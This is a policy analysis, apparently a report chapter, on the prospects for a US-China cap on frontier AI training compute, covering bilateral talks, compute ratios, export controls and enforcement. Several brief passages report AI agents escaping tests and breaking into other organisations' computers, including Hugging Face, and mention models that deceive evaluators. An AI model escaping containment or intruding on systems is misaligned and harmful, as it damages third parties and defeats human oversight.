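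The public also wanted slower AI development well before 2026, but the government imposed no cap. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72% of respondents preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The group that commissioned the survey favours caution, and its question differs from the one in the Associated Press poll, so the two figures do not show a trend. Together, they show that a large majority can hold this view for years without it becoming a priority for Congress.

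The midterm results suggest that AI now matters more to voters. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved local measures against data centres, about 33 by Landes's count and more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's. Landes attributes these votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The measures' effect on frontier training is uncertain, because a company that loses a site in one county can look for another.

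Republican opinion matters most for a treaty because it would need votes from Republican senators. Only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, and Republicans care more about competing with China. A senator from a Republican state could vote against a cap without defying most of their party's voters.

### Which government is further from a cap

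The US government now appears further from accepting a cap than the Chinese government, based on their public statements. Trump has said he will encourage AI rather than rein it in, and he opposes anything that controls or stifles it. Chinese officials have not said whether they would accept a limit on training, but they have called for internationally agreed rules and measures against loss of control, which Trump rejects or treats as a hoax.

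This comparison covers only the two countries' executive branches. In Congress, Sanders and Casar have proposed a bill to pause AI development, which goes further than anything a Chinese official has publicly proposed. The comparison is also weak evidence of what Beijing would sign. China's leaders want more computing power too, and nobody is likely to ask them to accept a limit while Trump rejects control this openly.

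## What the two governments have agreed in direct talks

Chinese and American officials have discussed AI at five main meetings since 2024, in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They have agreed that humans should keep control of certain military decisions and that the two governments should talk more, especially after an AI incident. They have not agreed to limit AI training, and there seems to be no public record of either side proposing a compute cap in these meetings.

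### Geneva, May 2024

The first formal talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed convinced at the meeting that the two governments needed an emergency channel for AI. Six months later a large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as an academic matter and quickly turned to export controls.

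MacCarthy and Schonander write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment similarly writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two sides expected different conversations, because the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks while the Chinese wanted the controls lifted.

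Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". If he is right, Chinese officials would distrust a compute cap proposed by Washington even if its terms were the same for both countries. A proposal from China, or from scientists in both countries, might have a better chance.

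All the named witnesses to the Geneva talks are American, and a Chinese delegate might describe the talks differently. The United States was already limiting China's access to AI chips, so a discussion of the dangers of advanced AI that left out the chips could have seemed one-sided to the delegate.

Former American officials also disagree about why the Chinese side showed so little interest. Sullivan believes Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, was coming. Extreme risks therefore seemed abstract to them, and if he is right, Beijing would see little danger for a cap to prevent. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is indifferent to AGI. He says the heads of China's top labs complain openly about their shortage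 of compute, and some fear they will never catch up. If China wants to reach the frontier but lacks the chips, as his account suggests, it might be interested in a cap that stopped the Americans first.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Peru after Trump won the presidential election, and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had declined to make such a commitment at Woodside a year earlier.

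Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written soon after that refusal, suggests two reasons for it. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of its nuclear decisions, so it was offering China nothing new in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it. The American government had itself removed a similar promise from a non-binding declaration on military AI because the promise might have stopped other states from signing.

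The Lima agreement therefore shows that Beijing can accept something within a year of refusing it. But the commitment required little of either country. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A compute cap would require leading labs in both countries to stop something they are doing now, so the governments would have to negotiate the restraint itself.

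The commitment is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The governments' wording does not rule out software that detects missiles or recommends a response, as long as a person decides whether to fire.

### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. That changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

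Beijing had another reason to worry, because it could not examine Mythos. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to strengthen their defences. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the organisations was Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

After the summit, the two governments described the result differently, and only Bessent stated a purpose. He said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said on 19 May that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

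Bessent's goal of keeping AI models from non-state actors would be harder on China than on the United States, because nearly all Chinese models are open for anyone to download. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as an attempt to use safety talks to hold back China's industry. Even a protocol that achieved everything Bessent wanted would govern only who could obtain finished models, so developers in both countries could keep training larger ones.

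The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of the summit as a whole. The White House published its results under the title *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two accounts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals, while Beijing was advertising a doctrine it calls "strategic stability". A Wall Street Journal analysis carried by To Vima (2026) described that doctrine as Xi's attempt to make Trump more predictable for the rest of his term and beyond. If so, China could value a standing AI dialogue because it steadies the relationship, so its agreement to talk is weak evidence that it wants limits on AI.

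### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington, the American government suggested that AI labs in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

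Many observers took a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV as Beijing's conditions for the talks. In it, CCTV asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and insisted that any rules bind American companies as well. It also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint regulation would go much further than self-policing and could conceivably include a limit on development, but the reported results of the talks do not mention joint regulation.

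The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wanted the Americans to ask China outright whether it was open to pacing. It noted that Bessent had based his refusal to pause on China's refusal, so Chinese cooperation might in theory change his answer. Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls to slow down, as Al Jazeera reported in *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). It is not known whether anyone asked the Chinese delegation about pacing.

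The first official AI dialogue under Trump was held the weekend before the state visit, during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent chaired the session, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. MacCarthy and Schonander had asked both governments to send senior officials with technical experts to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. Having two economic officials as chairs gave the talks political authority, but also placed them alongside the dispute over chips.

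This time the two governments reported similar results. China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House announced the same two measures in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but called the second the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Chinese officials have continued to say "AI", so the White House may have announced a little more agreement than there was. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two sides also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

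Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American lab's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Washington could use the channel to say that it was an accident. But they would first have to learn of the break-in from the lab, and then find a way to convince Beijing.

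Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that both countries would need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in in the example would meet Triolo's standard immediately, but might not meet Chan's until the hospital stopped working. Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and would quickly refer any incident involving nuclear command systems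 to the two leaders.

China seems to want firm rules for the channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to CCTV, draws on a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It lists what the two sides could settle in November:

- which situations count as a major risk, and which model behaviour as a serious loss of control
- which incidents to report, how soon, and what information to share
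- what should happen when a country fails to report
- how to give more countries a voice

A penalty for not reporting incidents would make use of the channel mandatory. Each government would also learn regularly what was going wrong in the other's labs, which would help anyone designing a limit on training. But reporting would not itself limit training, since a company could report every incident and still start a larger run.

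Each country also has an explanation for the talks that casts it as the leader in AI. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve them. These explanations make it easier for both leaders to hold talks, but they would be a poor basis for a compute cap, because a leader who believes he is winning has little reason to accept the same cap as his rival.

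### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and on renting them remotely. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new rules, sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

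According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese government also said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. The American government had not published its own account when the first news reports appeared.

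Bessent reported the most definite result, telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA found, however, that the agreement "was not included in any written statement". Xi's call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but too general to confirm it.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In one sentence quoted by The Straits Times, he said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, he said the two sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. The second version is much weaker, because a general could comply with it by approving an operation and then letting software choose every target. TechRadar noted that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Kitsch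 Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. On the same day, they and President Putin issued a declaration on nuclear risks, described in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Perhaps China did not want a text on military AI, or the two sides had not worked out the wording. Outsiders can hold the two governments only to an American official's description of the understanding on television.

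Trump made a vaguer and potentially much larger claim on 20 November, when he said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to NPR's report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Global Times reported only that Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, which is weaker than an agreement to create them.

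The next round of the SI Dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. As of early December, neither government seems to have published any results from it. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Limits on use, communication and development

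| Meeting | Result | Kind | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement reported | None | Participants' accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Limit on use | Both presidents affirmed it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between the governments | Communication | Separate statements with different emphases |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Communication | Published by both governments |
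| Washington, September 2026 | The SI Dialogue | Communication | Published by both governments, under different names |
| Washington, September 2026 | Faster work on military crisis communications | Communication | Announced by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military operations | Limit on use | Bessent's spoken account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI safety risks | Communication | Chinese account |
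| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Trump's spoken account |

None of these results limits AI development. Only the joint guardrails could still become a limit, and the rest of Trump's press conference makes this unlikely. He repeated that "Whoever wins SI wins" and urged American communities to accept new data centres. A day earlier in Shenzhen, he had opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology. If he has particular guardrails in mind, they probably concern how people use AI or how companies release it. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

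### Whether small steps lead to a limit

China's position has moved since 2023. It first refused the nuclear commitment and later accepted it. Its officials dismissed runaway AI in Geneva, but it later agreed to a channel that would probably be used for runaway agents. Before the Beijing summit, Singer wrote that concern about the most extreme risks was no longer one-sided. He cited the Shanghai AI Lab, which had developed its own tests for such risks and obtained results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found similar to his company's. Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal", and Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later ones.

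Some writers have also suggested next steps. Singer would begin with methods for testing models, such as how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and restrictions on release might eventually follow, once the two sides trust each other a little more.

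All of these steps concern models that already exist. To limit training, the governments would have to act before there was a model to test, and each would have to know what was happening inside the other's data centres. Shared tests would help them decide when a limit was necessary, but they could run such tests for years without getting closer to inspections.

The kind of talks that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend would make a cap even less likely. They want the two governments to exchange knowledge without bargaining, and say the governments should not even aim for a binding treaty or shared norms. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government would adopt the safeguards it thought sensible, regardless of what the other did. This suits testing, because a country gains from testing its own models whatever its rival does,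 but it does not suit a cap. Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and the only answer to that objection is a bargain in which each side stops because the other does.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, as proposing safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. But he thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on given their present relationship. His reason is that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to stop. He would tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. A larger lead might convince Beijing that it could not win the race, but it would also strengthen the suspicion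 that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

Chan also considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Americans also fear that an agreement could be a trap. The Los Angeles Times notes that Washington came to regret the terms on which China entered the World Trade Organization and negotiated with the Obama administration over cybersecurity. Remler, who wants the administration to keep its expectations realistic, might expect something similar from talks on a compute cap, with Beijing arguing that it was behind and asking for a higher limit.

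The record supports the pessimists on substance. After two and a half years, the two governments' agreements still cover only how AI is used and how they communicate about it, not how it is developed, and their latest limit on use is less well documented than the first. Progress has also not been steady. After Lima, the official dialogue lapsed for well over a year because a new American president did not want it.

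But what the two governments are willing to do together may change. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later the two governments held formal talks. Mythos had alarmed both of them, and then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. These shocks explain the timing better than any momentum from Lima. A worse incident could lead the two governments to consider limits they now refuse. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) allows for this in the second half of its title, "Don't count them out either".

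Export controls would be harder to keep out of negotiations over a compute cap than out of past talks. Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety commitments, and McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want the safety talks to exclude the controls. That is possible when the subject is a hotline, and the latest restrictions did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later. But a cap would limit compute, which the controls already limit for China alone, so Chinese negotiators could hardly discuss a cap without discussing the controls.

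## What each country does with chips, spending and domestic rules

Both governments are helping their companies build more computing power, but this does not prove that either would refuse a cap. Even if both preferred a joint cap to a race, each would keep building until the other signed, because stopping alone would only help its rival. A government's actions are better evidence of whether it would accept a cap when it turns down compute it could have had, lets its rival have more, or creates the legal powers a cap would need.

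### The balance of computing power

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The figure covers all the compute available to the labs, including what they use for experiments and serving customers, so American training runs are not necessarily 16 times as large. It also compares labs rather than countries. Epoch AI's national shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, give a ratio of about 7 to 1.

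IFP converted the ratio into time. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, it calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute and the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms give nearly the same answer, because together they raise a lab's effective compute about 15-fold a year:

5 × 3 = 15

log 16 ÷ log 15 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months

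The least certain input is the number of chips China has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating how much work Chinese companies do with them. The close match is partly luck, since ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is right within an order of magnitude. If Chinese labs had twice the compute that IFP assumes, the ratio would be 8 to 1 and the expected lead just under ten months.

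### The capability gap

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than expected given their compute. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports that the best ones score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. IFP attributes the better-than-expected performance mainly to distillation, which also means an American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat.

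These figures probably understate the American lead, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American labs often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the lead.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of only 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. A model can come that close in ordinary conversation and still be months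 behind on harder work. Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 had significantly weaker cyber capabilities than recent American models.

An equal cap would require the United States to give up its lead over China, which David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, put at six to nine months. American officials place a high value on even this short a lead, and Sacks concluded that "every month counts".

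### Spending and chip production

Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related investment, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Heffernan writes for a financial news site and relays the figures second-hand, so they are best treated as approximate. Most of the money comes from companies, and it reflects their managers' expectations of profit more than either government's willingness to sign an agreement. Spending on this scale gives American companies a strong reason to lobby against a cap, especially a national ceiling that would leave data centres idle.

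China depends more heavily on foreign chips than the spending suggests. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip), while Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. The US figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

Fast memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives the ratio of total output:

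2026: 73 × 3 = 219

2028: 11 × 9 = 99

China would roughly halve its relative disadvantage in two years and still make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

| Measure | United States to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available to the top labs | 16 to 1 | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| AI chip output in 2026, Huawei only for China | 43 to 111 to 1 | IFP, in Hudson Institute |
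| Technology companies' investment in 2026 | 7.5 to 1 | Goldman Sachs, in Heffernan |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | 23 to 1 | Stanford, in The Next Web |

China can nevertheless train very large models on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Epoch AI adds. At half utilisation:

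81,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

This site could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months. A cap would therefore constrain China, even though it has far fewer chips than the United States.

### The chips Beijing did not buy

In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's top chips. The Council on Foreign Relations had calculated that three million H200s would provide more AI computing power than Chinese factories could supply in total before 2028 or 2029. To protect China's own chip industry, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, 80,000 Hours reports, and few orders followed.

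This is the clearest case of either government knowingly accepting less compute than it could have had. Beijing was willing to let its labs fall further behind for a while, so it does not put the speed of AI development above everything else. But its aim was to become independent of American suppliers, and a cap on training compute would not obviously help with that.

Chinese companies still looked for compute elsewhere. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the American limits and are normally used for games and design. They also rented chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

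The American government hasn't behaved as though every month counted either. It approved the H200 sales, and Sacks himself pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He seems willing to give up some of the American lead for commercial reasons, which makes it harder to believe he could never do so for safety.

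### Export controls as a cap on one side

Export controls already limit how much compute China can obtain, but China did not agree to them and they do not limit the United States. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export powerful AI chips to China, and since December 2024 American rules have also covered fast memory.

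The 2022 US chip rule restricted chips partly by how quickly they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department switched to performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Regulators enforcing a compute cap would also have to deal with companies that redesign their products to fit the rule.

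US export controls don't cap any training run. A Chinese company with enough older chips and time can train a model of any size. Until recently it could also rent the newest chips, because the rules applied to shipments but not to remote use. According to IFP figures cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

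The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms of the rule, which took effect three days later:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power.
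- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence, unless the customer belongs to an American company that files monthly reports.
- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties file with the department.

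The limit on access equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half utilisation, this allows:

750 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 3.75 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A Chinese company that stayed at the chip limit could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but would need 42 years for one the size of Grok 4's. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so the company could rent more chips elsewhere, though it would struggle to train a single model across sites that aren't linked. If the Malaysian servers held the usual eight chips each, they contained 2,400 chips in total, more than three times the limit.

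The rule therefore comes close to capping the size of Chinese training runs on rented chips, but it is still a licensing rule, and officials will decide each application on its merits. They may also find the rule hard to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May, after the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access, that cloud controls depend on reliable technical enforcement and on deciding what it means to treat a service as an export.

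China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reported that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings. But the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump two days later did not mention chips. James Chen, a professor of diplomacy in Taiwan, expected Beijing to keep a low profile and wait for Washington's next move unless it had to respond. Beijing also had a trade truce to protect, which runs until 10 January 2027.

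The rule may already be having an effect. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It suggested that the capability gap could widen to nine months. The 90 days had barely begun, so if the report is right, data centres were probably cutting off Chinese customers early rather than waiting for a licence.

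### Leverage or containment

The controls could in theory help bring about a cap, since Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese limits on training. Officials grant licences case by case, so a president could offer much of this without Congress. The Chinese ministries' anger over rented chips also suggests they value what Washington is withholding.

Chip export controls give the United States leverage only if China knows what it would get for giving way, and no American official has said what that would be. Anthropic, one of the controls' main corporate supporters, defends them as a way to keep an authoritarian government from leading in AI rather than as something to trade. Trump tied future Blackwell sales to the age of the chip and asked for nothing in return. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far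 ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

If she is right, Chinese officials have good grounds to see the controls as containment. They would then suspect that a cap had the same purpose, particularly if Washington proposed it while tightening the controls. The US government reportedly hid trackers in some chip shipments to catch smugglers, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and this may make Beijing more suspicious of monitoring devices on chips.

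The record so far fits the containment argument better. Washington relaxed the controls in January and tightened them in November, and neither step produced a reported Chinese concession on AI development. The H200 episode also suggests that finished chips are a weak offer. Beijing would probably value relief more if it covered the chipmaking machines and memory that China needs to become independent. But Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

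The United States has never offered China an equal cap with specific relief, so none of this shows that China would refuse one. If China refused that offer, the refusal would be much stronger evidence than any so far, because Beijing could no longer blame containment.

### What China's AI rules cover

China's domestic rules would give it only part of what it needs to enforce a cap. Its binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, apply to services offered to the public. Some companies must pass a security assessment and file with regulators before they launch, Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Afterwards they must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

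These duties may not apply to a lab that offers no public service. They also may not apply to a lab that publishes a model for download, since it is unclear whether this counts as offering a service. A compute cap would have to apply when the training run began, before any service existed.

AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2026, is closer to the concerns behind a cap. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is guidance, and it gives no outside evaluator a legal right to follow a training run. The same committee has issued a practice guide on using AI agents safely and is consulting on another about developing them, but neither is a mandatory standard.

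No Chinese rule appears to use a compute threshold, while the EU, California and New York all have one. The lack of a threshold is weak evidence that China would oppose compute limits, because China regulates AI mainly by what a service does to its users. It also means that Chinese officials have little practice in counting FLOP, which American states and the European Commission are beginning to learn. China would therefore be less prepared to measure and report training runs.

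China's cyberspace regulator called on 1 September for vigilance about frontier models getting past sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. If Beijing decided that such models were dangerous, it could quickly write a threshold into binding rules without waiting for a divided legislature.

### Whether each government could enforce a cap at home

The Chinese government can stop a company quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. The Communist Party has committees inside large private companies, and the small number of H200 orders suggests that AI companies obey when told to do without compute. An order to halt one large training run would probably succeed.

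A lasting cap would be harder because Chinese regulators are not independent of the leadership. The greater danger for the United States is that Beijing would secretly approve a forbidden training run and the regulator would certify that none had happened, rather than that a lab would defy Beijing. Washington would have no reason to trust that certification without its own evidence.

Local governments create a different problem, because they want the investment and prestige that data centres bring. During the campaign against smog in the 2010s, some local officials protected polluting factories by under-reporting emissions or disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials might similarly help a favoured lab disguise a training run. In 2021, China banned cryptocurrency mining, which also uses racks of specialised chips. Most large mines closed or moved abroad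 within months, but some mining continued in secret. A frontier training run needs far more chips in one place than a hidden mine does, so it would be easier to find, at least while the cap was high.

The United States has fewer companies to watch, and satellite images and permit records already show their largest sites. But its record with the export controls is discouraging. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of chips from Nvidia over two years. Megaspeed denies the accusation, and critics faulted the Commerce Department for failing to act. The department then issued the November rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, after Bessent had complained about its delays.

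American regulators aren't fully independent of industry or politics either. According to 80,000 Hours, The New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped AI policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved the arrangement. American companies could also challenge a cap in court. A lawsuit might delay the cap for years, but it would make a secret exemption harder to keep. A Chinese negotiator would worry more about a president who stopped enforcing the cap than about fraud by an American lab.

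Military programmes would be the hardest to bring under a cap in both countries. Washington justified its 2022 controls as a way to slow China's military modernisation, so it already assumes that computing power in Chinese companies can reach the armed forces. If a cap applied only to companies, either government could move a forbidden training run into a military data centre. If it also covered the armed forces, each government would have to let its main rival inspect some of its most secret sites, and neither has said publicly that it would.

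## What companies' voluntary limits have achieved

The only voluntary limits on frontier training so far are ones that companies set for themselves. Several developers promised to hold back if a model became too dangerous. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted some of their training after their models escaped from tests or broke into other people's computers. None of these limits capped the FLOP used in training.

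### The pledges of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, which reproduces the text, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu among them. The signatories promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government, which organised the pledge with South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

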